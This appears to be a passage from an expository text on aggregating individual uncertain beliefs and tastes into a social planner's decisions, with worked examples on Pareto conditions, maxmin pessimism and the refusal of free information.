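The principle does better when it applies only to outcomes that people rank in the same way. The planner's utility is again a weighted sum of individual utilities, and for every combination of one plausible belief per person, the planner's range must contain a mixture of those beliefs. Suppose the reform gives both Ann and Bob 30 in state one and −70 in state two, so that it breaks even when the probability of state one is 0.7. Ann finds probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, so she is undecided. Bob finds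 0.2 to 0.3 plausible, so he opposes the reform. The result of Danan and his co-authors would allow the planner to adopt 0.8 alone and choose the reform. The new condition forbids this, because the combination of 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob requires the planner to consider some probability between those two.

With two states, the condition lets the planner use a single probability, such as 0.5, when Ann's and Bob's ranges don't overlap, as here. When the ranges do overlap, the planner's range must include every probability in the overlap, because both people might choose it. The planner can then use a single probability only if the overlap is a single number. If everyone has the same range and the planner obeys both common-taste principles, the planner must adopt exactly that range.

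*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) applies the principle to people who agree about the odds but are unsure of their own tastes. Each person has a set of utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only if it is better under all of them. The impossibility does not arise here, provided that everyone is sure about the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes. For every way of choosing one utility function from each person's set, the planner's set must contain a weighted sum of the chosen functions, up to rescaling.

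A fair coin toss that gives everyone either 100 or 16 illustrates the condition. Suppose Ann isn't sure whether her utility is the logarithm or the square root of well-being, and Bob isn't sure whether his is the square root or equal to well-being. The toss is worth 40 or 49 to Ann and 49 or 58 to Bob. Neither finds it at least as good as a sure 55 on every curve they consider, so the planner must not either. A planner who used only Bob's straight line would violate the condition. Since both people consider the square root, it must be in the planner's set. Uncertainty about utility therefore works differently from uncertainty about probabilities, which can combine with conflicting tastes to produce misleading agreement. People who share probabilities can disagree only about tastes.

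### What it costs to avoid a single number

A planner who accepts only rankings that hold at every probability in a range will often be unable to rank the options, but must still decide whether to build the bridge. Kurata and Nakamura discuss completing the ranking in a separate step, which values each option at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility. The planner then has to justify the weights instead of a probability. For F after equalising, the lowest and highest values are 113.6 and 156.8, compared with 124.1 for G. The planner therefore chooses F if the weight on the lowest value is below about 0.76, which is the same as choosing F if the probability is above 0.473.

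Always using the lowest value gives a complete ranking but can make the planner too cautious. Suppose everyone's utility equals their well-being and the planner's probabilities for state one range from 0.4 to 0.7. One project pays everyone 10 in state one, another pays everyone 10 in state two, and each costs everyone 4.5. The planner values the first payment at 4, using the probability 0.4, and the second at 3, using 0.7, so it would reject either project on its own. Together, the projects would give everyone 10 for sure, at a cost of 9. The planner is pessimistic about state one when judging the first project and about state two when judging the second, which no single belief allows.

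Planners who use the worst belief may also refuse free information. Fleurbaey and Zuber list this, along with making plans that the planner will later abandon, among the irrational patterns that return when a planner is averse to uncertain odds. Suppose the same planner can give everyone either a sure 4.5 or a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin toss matches the state, meaning heads in state one or tails in state two. The coin is independent of the state, so the chance of a match is 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5, whatever the probability p of state one. The bet is therefore worth 5, and the planner prefers it to the sure 4.5.

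Suppose the planner can look at the coin before choosing. If it shows heads, the bet pays in state one, which may have a probability as low as 0.4, so the bet is worth 4. If it shows tails, the bet pays in state two, which may have a probability as low as 0.3, so the bet is worth 3. Either way the planner will switch to the sure 4.5. Knowing this in advance, the planner would give up almost 0.5 per person to avoid seeing the coin, although the coin reveals nothing about which state is true. A planner who only withholds judgment doesn't reverse the decision, but after seeing the coin can no longer rank the bet against the sure 4.5, even though the bet was better at every probability in the range before the toss.
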